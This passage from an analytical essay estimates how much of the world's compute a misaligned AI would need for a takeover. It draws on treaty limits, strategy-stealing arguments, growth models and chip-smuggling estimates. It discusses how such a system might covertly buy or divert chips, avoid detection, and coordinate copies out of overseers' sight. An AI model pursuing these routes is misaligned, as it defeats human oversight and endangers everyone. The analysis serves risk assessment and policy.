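The 16 H100e limit is not an estimate of what a takeover needs. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and that they chose cautious limits because setting them too high could be disastrous. They believe 10^24 operations is below the dangerous level for 2025 algorithms. The 16 H100e limit therefore has two safety margins, one from the cautious training rule and one from the time a small cluster would need to break that rule.

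They do, however, believe there is some absolute threshold. One objection is that new chips will soon reduce the old ones to a small share of the total. They answer that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", and not only from their share. They also expect the safe limit to shrink as algorithms improve. At the standard rate of threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100e would have to fall to 0.6 after three years, less than a single H100. This is why the treaty would also ban much AI research.

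The treaty would offer little protection if Byrnes is right. An unregistered cluster could perform 10^23 operations, a human lifetime's worth, in about ten weeks. The treaty would require approval for such a run, but inspectors would have no easy way to notice it, and Scher and colleagues admit that their plan wouldn't be robust to a method that needed far less compute. The treaty also does little about dangerous models that already exist. Sixteen H100e are enough to run Kimi K2.6, and the draft relies on stopping development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run.

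### The shares these positions imply

None of these writers gives a share of the world's compute, so the table converts their figures using a stock of 40 million H100e. Where an author gives only operations per second, it assumes that chips run at 40% of peak speed. The results differ by a factor of several hundred million, mostly because the writers are counting different things. Byrnes's figure for a single copy, for example, covers only the compute to run one human-level mind. The danger he describes involves an army of a million very fast minds, which would need at least 0.3% of the stock, and about 3% if each thought ten times as fast as a person.

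| Position | Stated by the author | Derived compute, H100e | Derived share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, at Karnofsky's running cost | About 300 million copies | 40 million | About 100% |
| Numbers, at Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 | The same 300 million, as digital workers | 20 million (0.5 to 360 million) | About 50% (1% to 900%) |
| Quality, Sable's sixteen hours | 200,000 GPUs | 200,000, if they are H100s | 0.5% |
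| Quality, one copy of a very large model | No figure | 75 | 0.0002% |
| Efficiency, a million copies at human speed | At most 10^14 operations a second per copy | 130,000 | 0.3% |
| Efficiency, one copy | One gaming computer | 0.13 | 0.0000003% |
| Precedent, Cortés at Tenochtitlan | About 1,000 Spaniards | None | 0.2% to 0.6% of the soldiers, not of compute |
| Treaty limit, a precaution and not an estimate | 16 H100e | 16 | 0.00004% |

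## The case that the share must be large compared with the defenders'

Most of the arguments for a small threshold leave out what other people's AI systems would be doing. In mid-2026, an attacker with the reference share of 1% would have had 400,000 H100e, and everyone else would have had about 39.6 million. If those other chips ran systems that were as capable as the attacker's and that people could trust, the attacker would be in a weak position. The threshold would then be a certain proportion of the defenders' compute.

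### Copying the attacker's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a world in which people control 99% of all resources and a misaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group could have its own AI seek influence the way the misaligned one does. The 99 groups and the misaligned AI would be equally strong and equally skilled, so each should expect to end up with about 1%. People as a whole would keep 99%, and they could do better by joining forces to shut down the misaligned AI.

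The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games. In tic-tac-toe, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy, and an extra mark on the board never hurts. This proves that the first player can at least draw, without showing how. Christiano similarly assumes that for every strategy open to the AI, an equally good one exists for a group of people with the same resources, without specifying what it is. It may not be a copy of the AI's strategy, since if the AI releases a virus, people gain nothing by releasing another.

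The argument works only if people hold most of the resources and don't use them to fight each other. They must also have AI systems that are loyal and as capable as the attacker's, and must let these systems act in time. Resources must also be worth about as much in defense as in attack.

Christiano treats loyalty as the essential condition. If nobody knows how to align a highly capable system, the attacker can plan in ways that people can't safely copy, however many chips they own.

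Even loyal systems may be held back by the people they serve. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one with no user, and that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that a good assistant would gather resources according to what its user would want on reflection, without needing the user to understand every step. But he worried that people might hand their resources to a misaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) adds that people may not trust good AI systems enough to let them fight bad ones.

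Delay and distrust among the defenders could greatly lower the share an attacker needs, because the attacker has to match only the compute they actually use for defense. If the defenders put 1% of their compute into defense, an attacker with 1% of the world stock would have about as much. Nobody knows how quickly the owners of the other chips could agree to switch them from ordinary work to defense.

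### When attack is cheaper than defense

Attack may also take fewer resources than defense. *The strategy-stealing assumption* allows for this, since an AI could threaten to kill people and might be far less fragile itself. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "many-to-one" problem, in which a defender has to close every gap because an attacker needs to find only one.

If it takes *k* units of resources to stop one unit used for attack, then:

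share the attacker needs = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

The attacker needs half of all resources if *k* is 1, 10% if *k* is 9, and 1% if *k* is 99. One critic of Christiano's argument thinks a group with 0.25% of the world's resources would probably win today, which implies that *k* is about 400.

The value of *k* depends on the kind of attack. It may be enormous for an engineered disease and close to 1 for a contest over customers or chip orders. It is also probably higher for destruction than for domination, so the case for a relative threshold is stronger for a decisive advantage than for a catastrophe. The two overlap, though, because an AI that killed most people would have few defenders left to dominate, provided it could keep its chips and power plants running without those people.

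### How fast a small share could grow

An attacker that starts with too small a share can try to grow. Let *s* be the attacker's share, so that *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) is the ratio of its resources to everyone else's. If the attacker's resources grow at a rate *a* and everyone else's at a rate *b*, then after *t* years:

new ratio = old ratio × e^((*a* − *b*)*t*)

At a share of 1% the ratio is 1 to 99, and at 50% it is 1 to 1, so the ratio has to grow 99-fold:

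*t* = ln 99 ÷ (*a* − *b*) ≈ 4.6 ÷ (*a* − *b*)

If the attacker's resources double every year relative to the rest, *a* − *b* is 0.69 and the climb from 1% to 50% takes about 6.6 years. If they grow tenfold every year instead, *a* − *b* is 2.3 and the climb takes about 2 years. If the two rates are equal, the attacker stays at 1%.

| Resources needed to stop one unit of attack (*k*) | Share the attacker needs | Years from 1%, doubling each year relative to the rest | Years from 1%, growing tenfold |
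|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 10% | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 1% | 0 | 0 |

These rates are fast by present standards. If a developer quadrupled its compute every year while everyone else's grew 2.5-fold, its compute would grow 1.6-fold a year relative to theirs, and it would need almost ten years to get from 1% to 50% of the total. If the rest of the industry kept growing at its current pace, a developer with 400,000 H100e would need 10 million after one year to have grown tenfold relative to the rest. But better algorithms count as growth too, so an AI that found large improvements and kept them secret could gain on the rest without buying more chips.

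The formula also separates a lasting advantage in growth from a one-time gain. Christiano grants that a misaligned AI might care more about the distant future than people do, and so might save and invest more of what it has, but he thinks this would give it only a one-time gain. If that gain tripled the attacker's ratio, its share would rise from 1% to about 3% and stay there.

Growth might instead speed up as an economy gets larger, since AI would let people turn output into more labor and more labor into more output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, models this by making an economy's growth rate proportional to its size. An isolated attacker with 1/99 of the defenders' resources would then start out growing 1/99 as fast and would keep falling further behind.

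Trade changes this, because countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries trade with each other. Even then, it would have to stop others from copying its technology, which he thinks would take a large and well-coordinated effort. A small attacker can also trade to avoid isolation, but its partners then grow too.

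### Whether one project could pull ahead

Kokotajlo and Christiano argued about a similar question in 2019, under Kokotajlo's post "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage". A soft takeoff is a transition to advanced AI that resembles the Industrial Revolution but goes 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo reasoned that a technological lead of 30 years has probably been enough for a decisive advantage since the Industrial Revolution. In a soft takeoff, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might therefore be enough, and companies often have leads of that length. The leading project could also hoard its own discoveries while using everyone else's.

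Christiano objected that a project that hoards its technology gives up the money it could make by selling it. Competitors that do sell can buy more compute and make more discoveries, so the hoarder falls behind. A project with more compute than all the others together would already have to account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and would be more like a coalition of states than a company. If a much smaller project could win just by being larger than any other, investors would have to be overlooking something extremely valuable. He thought that anyone who predicted this should explain why the market would fail so badly.

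Kokotajlo answered that he had meant more compute than any other single project, not more than all of them combined. A project could go for years without selling much, since DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept paying. He also doubted that anyone could take over the world by selling good products, because governments would eventually tax, nationalize or copy the seller. Rivals could form a coalition, but a large one would leak its secrets to the leader. Christiano did accept that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

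Wei Dai suggested that a company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI developers now do roughly this, selling access to their models while keeping the parameters secret. The secrecy is incomplete, since competitors can train their own models on those models' answers.

Christiano's point about markets is persuasive for an ordinary company, but less so for a misaligned system. Investors price chips by what ordinary buyers can earn with them, which doesn't include the value of taking over the world. A system that could take over with 400,000 H100e would value them far above the market price, and chip prices wouldn't reflect this even if the market was working well. The system also wouldn't have to choose between selling and hoarding, because its developer would be selling its services and buying more chips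 anyway.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), Kokotajlo withdrew part of his earlier argument about decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. He compares two projects to two cars speeding up on a ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The gap widens in meters but stays at three seconds. If a strong wind pushes both cars, as published research helps both projects, the gap in seconds shrinks. A leader that makes only a small part of the world's discoveries will therefore tend to lose its lead as progress speeds up.

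Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. That is at least twice the 11% to 15% of running AI compute that OpenAI, the largest user, had at the end of 2025, although a share of compute isn't the same as a share of research. He also pointed out that small groups often gain control of large ones. A company that could take over the US government from inside, through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, wouldn't have to fight it. He usually imagines that AI systems have already taken over the company.

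One reader of the review proposed economic size as an upper limit on the threshold. An AI with more than half of the world's output could probably win by military force, without unproven persuasion technology, so the threshold should be below that. It seems reasonable to treat 50% as sufficient rather than necessary.

The argument resumed in 2025 in comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo now argued that spies and engineers work at human speed, so a rival without advanced AI could not copy inventions fast enough to matter. With progress at 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of normal progress. His first example had Israel six months ahead with 5% of the world's compute, against a United States with more than ten times as much. He dropped it midway because he thought the United States would catch up quickly with that much compute,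 and simply assumed that the six-month lead lasted. His dropping the example is notable support for the relative view, because he thinks small forces can win.

### Cheaper training helps large holders too

The defenders also benefit as a fixed level of AI ability gets cheaper to reach, though this trend is one of the main reasons to think a small share might eventually be enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone gets better performance from the same budget. The largest investors therefore reach new abilities first and can stay ahead while older abilities spread.

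How much warning a lead in compute gives depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. Suppose a developer has nine times as much compute as a smaller actor, both amounts stay fixed, and both know the same methods. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the smaller actor reaches the same ability two years later. If it falls 16- to 60-fold a year, as MIRI's newer estimate suggests, the delay is only six to ten months. The defenders would have to find the danger and prepare for it within that time.

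A better model doesn't always help the defender, because some tasks have a performance ceiling beyond which further improvement makes no practical difference, and smaller actors can then catch up. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. If a takeover depended on an ability like that, the compute the attacker needed would depend little on how much the defenders had. In direct contests such as high-speed trading or a lawsuit, though, even a slight lead can decide the outcome, so the attacker would have to match the best defender. An actor with more compute can also run more copies of its model, or run them faster, which helps with jobs such as looking for intrusions even when both sides' models are equally good.

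Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone has equal access to better methods. That is unlikely if the leading companies keep theirs secret, which would lengthen their advantage. But if the largest investors reach dangerous abilities first, the first dangerous system is likely to appear inside one of them, possibly before its developer has noticed what it can do, and the defenders might then be the ones six months behind.

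### Factories, trials and rival states

Compute is only one of the defenders' resources. One objection to Karnofsky's scenario, in which hundreds of millions of human-level AI systems appear around 2036, is that most of their work would have to wait on physical processes. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from the lab to patients, and new energy technologies can take decades. Even an excellent design has to be prototyped, manufactured, approved as safe and sold. The company that had the AI might have exclusive access to it for only six months to two years, and its competitors would spend that time lobbying against it.

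Rival governments may be a bigger obstacle than slow factories. A state that saw another country about to gain permanent superiority might steal the technology, race to build its own or attack the data centers. An AI with 1% of the world's compute starts with no army and hardly any factories, so its overall share of the resources that matter in such a conflict is much less than 1%.

One reply is that software needs no factory, and a company with valuable designs could borrow against them long before it had made anything. Another is that rivalry between states could help the AI. A government afraid of sabotage might put its best systems in fortified sites with their own power supply, staffed by isolated and fiercely loyal people. A misaligned system would then have the protected headquarters that Karnofsky thinks it needs, without having to seize it or trick anyone into providing it.

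Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent workforce could get around the physical limits. In the 2025 discussion, he put the chance that it could design and build microscopic robots in under three months at between 5% and 50%, using perhaps thousands of laboratories bought for the purpose. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5% but expected existing companies to have more bargaining power. He argued that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, could refuse a poor offer and wait six months for the second-best AI developer. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could hack ASML, buy it or hire away its staff and suppliers.

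Davidson also worked out how fast a single company would have to build. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, meaning factories, machines, buildings and so on. A company that started with $1 trillion would pass that in nine months if its capital doubled every month:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

He originally bet against this because he expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AI reached human level. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, even if everyone else's capital did not grow. He later found faster doubling more plausible because the AI would already have improved itself far beyond human level by the time the building began.

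This disagreement about doubling times is probably the most important one for the relative threshold. People would have several years to respond to an attacker with a small share if physical capital takes a year to double, but less than a year if it takes a month.

Material assets can also make a small amount of compute decisive. Suppose a modest AI system could choose targets in a nuclear war much better than any general. Many companies could build it, but only a state with a large arsenal could use it, and that state might gain a temporary decisive advantage with hardly any compute. Share of compute is therefore a poor measure of power when the scarce resource is something else.

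### A hidden project while everyone else grows

On the relative view, secret projects become less dangerous as the open ones grow. This point came up in discussion of AI 2040, a plan from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under Plan A, the recommended version, the United States and China would keep building AI in data centers that both could inspect.

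Some readers asked why the two governments shouldn't dismantle the chip industry instead. A member of the plan's team answered that this might work as well or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 GPUs might then matter a lot. Under Plan A, such a project would confer little advantage because the declared projects would keep growing. If the declared chips were gone, by 2040 it could have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while negotiations over a safe restart dragged on.

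If those 100,000 GPUs were H100s, they would have been 0.25% of the world stock in mid-2026 and would be 0.05% of the roughly 200 million H100e in the plan's scenario at the start of 2029. If the other chips were destroyed, they would be nearly 100% of what was left. The hidden project's share would rise about 2,000-fold without its owner buying any more chips. If the danger depends instead on the absolute amount of compute, the 100,000 GPUs are equally dangerous whether or not the others are destroyed, and destroying the others at least removes the other places where a dangerous system could arise.

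The team's more detailed scenario gives the hidden project 500,000 H100e, against roughly 100 million that the declared projects use for research. When a reader asked why the hidden project would need more than ten years for work that open companies might otherwise finish in about one, the answer was that it had so much less compute. If progress were proportional to compute, a project with 1/200 as much would need about 200 years, so the estimate must allow for diminishing returns, leaked ideas or both. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) similarly estimates that if inspectors missed 1.5% of a country's compute, a secret military project using it would need over a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

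These estimates are weak evidence for any particular number of years. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. The plan would also make AI research public, which would help a hidden project keep up. The plan relies on most progress coming from training runs too large for the hidden project to match. If Byrnes is right that someone will find a far more efficient algorithm, a secret group with 100,000 GPUs would already have more than enough hardware, and the size of the declared projects would protect people only if those projects found the algorithm first.

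A majority isn't much use to a side that stops growing, either. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. If the two started out equal, after ten years the American economy would be nine times as large as the Chinese one and have 90% of their combined output.

### When the defenders' AIs are copies of the attacker

So far, 1% of the world's compute has belonged to the attacker and 99% to the defenders. But the defenders' chips would be running AI models too, and many of those might be copies of the same misaligned one. If a fraction *q* of the defenders' compute changed sides:

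attacker's new share = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

If the attacker started with 1% of the compute (*s*) and 30% of the defenders' compute changed sides (*q*), the attacker's share would jump to about 31% without anyone buying, stealing or moving chips. An attacker whose compute grew tenfold a year relative to the rest would need about 20 months to go from 1% to 31%. If half of the defenders' compute changed sides, the attacker would have a majority at once.

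Kokotajlo had come to think something like this was the most plausible path to disaster by the time he wrote his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He describes it as a coup in which powerful AI systems decide it is time to join together and overturn the old order. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has suggested that the first generation of highly capable systems will probably be all aligned or all misaligned, because copying a design that works would be cheaper than inventing another.

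Identical training doesn't guarantee cooperation, however. If each copy wants only to score well on its own task, it gains nothing from another copy's success. Copies with a common goal would still have to agree on when to act without alerting the people watching them, or each work out the same moment independently. They would probably predict each other better than people can. But a copy that has spent months on different work, with different instructions, may no longer be a reliable guide to what the others will do.

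Defenders could reduce the risk by using models from different developers to check each other. Plan A would have AI systems from other companies and countries monitor every system in the inspected data centers. This should work well against a fault in only one developer's model. It would be less reliable if the fault came from training methods that all the developers share, or if different misaligned systems made a bargain with each other.

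At the end of 2025, no single developer's models could have brought a majority of the world's running compute to a takeover. Even if the models of the five largest American developers had all been misaligned and had gained control of every chip those developers used, they would probably have had a little less than half.

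## What buying or diverting chips would leave in the chip market

An AI system that couldn't use a large developer's chips would have to get its own. Buying the reference share of 400,000 H100e would cost roughly $8 billion to $9 billion. The seller would notice the order, but outsiders might not, because the chip market has grown so large. Smugglers have probably moved more than 400,000 H100e of compute into China, and nobody has publicly located most of it.

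### The price of 400,000 H100e

The cost depends on the chip. One H100 cost about $25,000 to $31,000 in August 2026 (Laurent, 2026, *Data Center GPU Prices*). Newer chips cost more each but less for the same amount of compute. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so 160,000 of them would be enough to supply about 400,000 H100e. Buyers mostly get GB300s in racks of 72, and Epoch AI cites a report that Apple paid $3.7 million to $4 million per rack.

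| What the buyer orders | Quantity | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 400,000 | $25,000 to $31,000 | $10.0 to $12.4 billion |
| GB300s, at Epoch AI's average price | 160,000 | $38,000 to $49,000 | $6.1 to $7.8 billion |
| GB300 racks, at Apple's price | about 2,200 | $3.7 to $4 million | $8.2 to $8.9 billion |

Apple's price is probably the best guide to what a newcomer would pay, because Apple doesn't buy AI chips on the scale of the hyperscalers, which get discounts. None of the totals includes a building, cooling or electricity.

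Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for August to October 2026, so the purchase would be about 8% of that, or one week's sales. It would be about 4% of the compute sold by all chip makers, projected at 9 million H100e for the third quarter. Broadcom's TPU shipments alone were five times the reference share in that quarter, by Epoch AI's count.

Nvidia's hyperscale customers spent $60.1 billion in the same three months, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If there were five of these customers, they spent an average of $12 billion each, and the reference share would cost about 70% of that.

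An unknown buyer would fall into Nvidia's other group of data center customers, which covers smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses. An $8.5 billion purchase would be 18% of the $47.5 billion this group spent. But the group's spending had almost tripled in a year, rising by about $31 billion, so someone who saw only the total would have no reason to think it included an unusual purchase.

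### Who would see the order

Nvidia would be the first to notice a new customer's order for 2,200 racks. Chips are scarce, so the company has to choose which orders to fill, and the newcomer would have to persuade it to fill this one. Nvidia's total sales would hardly change, because it can already sell nearly everything it makes. Between them, its other customers would wait about a week longer for their chips without knowing why.

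Nvidia inspects some large orders. In one smuggling case that Epoch AI lists, a $120 million order that a broker arranged for a Chinese electrical appliance company was big enough to require a visit from Nvidia's staff. The reference share would cost about 70 times as much as that order.

However, a chip maker's records often show only an intermediary, not the final customer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that complete servers made up only about 20% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2023. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold most of the other servers, so they, not Nvidia, dealt with the final customer.

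The US government has tried to close this gap for some sales. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes rules from January 2026 that require chip makers to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and to prove that those customers do the same for their own customers. The rules came with a decision to let China buy certain chips, so they may not apply to a sale inside the United States.

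Large chip purchases can also show up in customs records, since most AI chips leave Taiwan on their way to a buyer. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, Tom's Hardware reported. The increase was publicly visible, but its cause was unclear. Malaysia might have been building its own AI data centers or passing chips on to China, and buyers were also hurrying to get ahead of a new American export rule.

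A misaligned system that diverted its own developer's chips would leave none of these signs. The developer might later order more chips to replace the missing capacity, but those orders would look like ordinary growth.

### How much compute smugglers have moved into China

Chip smuggling to China is the best-measured case of people acquiring compute against the rules. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3% of the world's compute, a third of China's, and about as much as xAI had at the time. It was also 1.65 times the mid-2026 reference share. Fortune (2026) reported that the smuggling was still going on in May 2026.

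Epoch AI made two estimates from different evidence and then combined them. The first looks at diversion, meaning how chips leave legitimate supply chains. It starts with court documents and news investigations and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling:

smuggled compute = compute in known cases × part that really reached China ÷ part of all smuggling that investigators detect

The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up almost 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips equal about 111,000 H100e. No court has established that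 either set of chips went to China, and Epoch models the share of Megaspeed's missing chips that went there as anywhere from none to all.

The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling investigators detect, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. If we count three quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the smaller cases, then take off 20% for inaccurate reports, about 150,000 H100e remain. Epoch's central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, which would make the true total about 600,000. (Epoch's full simulation gives 530,000.) If investigators detect 80%, the total is 190,000, and if they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch based its guess partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

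The second estimate is based on resale inside China. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch multiplies the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each. The middle of its ranges is about 75 sellers, each selling 1,600 chips a year, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through brokers, so it adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports. A few very large sellers could raise the total a lot. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

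The two estimates are reasonably close, but they aren't fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Each also has a long tail of very high values, and Epoch points out that averaging such estimates raises the median and narrows the range. This is why the combined figure is closer to the resale estimate, even though Epoch gave the diversion estimate more weight.

### Earlier estimates

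The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had made a similar estimate for 2024 alone. Its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, used that median for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025.

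| Period | CNAS, H100e | ChinaTalk, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | no estimate | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The CNAS figure of 103,000 is Epoch's conversion of the 140,000 chips, some of which were older and slower than the H100. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100e. Epoch's totals are higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers brought in newer chips. Its chip counts are much closer to the others.

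This agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, since ChinaTalk borrowed a number from CNAS and Epoch borrowed part of its method. The estimates also depend heavily on a few cases. The announcement of the Supermicro case by prosecutors raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

### China's total compute

ChinaTalk also estimated all the compute that Chinese companies could use, by adding up every way of getting it.

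| Source of compute | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total was about 14% of the world stock at the end of 2025. The chips inside China came to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9%, which roughly matches the 10% Epoch AI found from customs records.

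A second ChinaTalk article, written independently, started from the compute needed to train and run China's AI models and also got about 2.8 million. This agreement is better evidence than the agreement about smuggling, because the methods have little in common. Both estimates have wide margins of error, though, and ChinaTalk claims only to be right within a factor of ten.

An official Chinese figure doesn't settle the matter. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 800,000 H100e if the speech meant 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if it meant 16-bit ones.

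### A visible trade in chips nobody can find

There was plenty of evidence of a large trade in banned chips. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for them on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warned that the sellers' figures were probably unreliable. In 2025, according to PC Gamer, the Financial Times found black-market racks selling for around $489,000, a premium of about 50%.

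Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling.

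Investigators cannot tell from any of this where the chips are. If Epoch's median is right, known cases account for at most 43% of the smuggled compute. Even in a known case, the people accused of diverting the chips are usually identified, but not the data center that ended up with them. Prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million worth of the Supermicro servers reached China, which would be about 29,000 H100e. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found diverted chips in six months of government records and said its count almost certainly understated the total.

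Nvidia may not have known about much of this trade either. The Financial Times found that Chinese distributors had sold $1 billion of restricted chips in three months of 2025. Nvidia told the newspaper it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

The estimates also came late. CNAS published its figure for 2024 in June 2025, and Epoch published its figure for 2025 in April 2026. A government relying on them would have learned the approximate size of the trade four to six months after the year ended, and by then many of the chips had probably been running for much longer than that.

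### How an AI buyer would differ from a smuggler

Smugglers in China have advantages that an AI system would lack. Selling banned American chips isn't illegal there, so sellers can advertise, and American inspectors can't enter a Chinese data center without permission. An AI system would have to keep its chips in some country, and that country's government could switch them off once it knew about them. The system would also need people or companies to sign contracts, receive deliveries and install the machines, and any of them might report something odd.

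It would also need far more compute under one owner's control than any known smuggling customer has ordered. One Chinese seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Even the appliance company's $120 million order was for about 2,400 chips, less than 1% of the reference share. Epoch estimates that the whole black market took about ten months of 2025 to move 400,000 H100e, and those chips went to many users.

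The purchase would cost $8 billion or more, which exceeds CoreWeave's revenue for 2025. A business spending that much on chips would have banks, investors or customers behind it, and they would normally ask what the chips were for.

But an AI buyer might have a large advantage over a smuggler, because it might not break any rule. Export investigators look for chips on their way to a banned country or company. If an American firm bought chips legally but in practice served a misaligned system, investigators might easily find the chips and still have no reason to worry, because the firm would look like any other fast-growing AI business. Epoch's guess that investigators detect a quarter of smuggling is therefore weak evidence of how likely they are to notice such a firm.

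The smuggling figures suggest that around 3% of the world's compute can go unaccounted for in the chip trade, even while governments, journalists and chip makers are looking for it. They don't show that a single hidden buyer could gather that much.

### Why prices are a weak sign

A very large buyer should push chip prices up, but a sudden rise is not a clear warning, because ordinary demand can also cause one, as it did in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for an H100 had risen 40% by the spring. It attributes this to demand for AI services, especially Anthropic's, whose annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter. Popular open models and newly funded AI companies also needed chips.

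Rents jumped again in late summer. The price of renting an H100 rose from $2.69 an hour in early August to $3.28 in early September, a 22% increase, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips had apparently turned to older ones.

An economist's rule of thumb shows how little one buyer might add to this:

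percentage rise in price ≈ percentage of the supply taken ÷ elasticity of demand

The elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut back when the price rises by 1%. With an illustrative elasticity of 0.5, a buyer who took 1% of the world's compute off the market would raise prices by about 2%. If long contracts tied up most chips and left only a tenth of the world's compute available for rent, the same buyer would take 10% of what was available and raise rents by about 20%. Rents rose by almost exactly that much in August 2026, and that rise had an ordinary explanation.

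Prices are also hard to measure. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised rate was 29% higher and came from only 36 listings. A 2% effect on prices would not be detectable in such data.

The gap between black-market and legal prices is more informative. General demand for AI doesn't explain a 50% premium, which shows that somebody badly wants chips and can't buy them legally. The gap also seems to respond to policy, since black-market demand appeared to fall when the United States again allowed sales of the weaker H20. But an AI system that could buy through a legal company would have no reason to pay the premium.

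### Tracking 98.5% of the chips

AI 2040's Plan A would replace these indirect signs with a register of chips. The United States and China would first locate all existing AI chips and then move them to data centers that both could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips. Most are in data centers as big as small cities, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead inspectors to most of the others.

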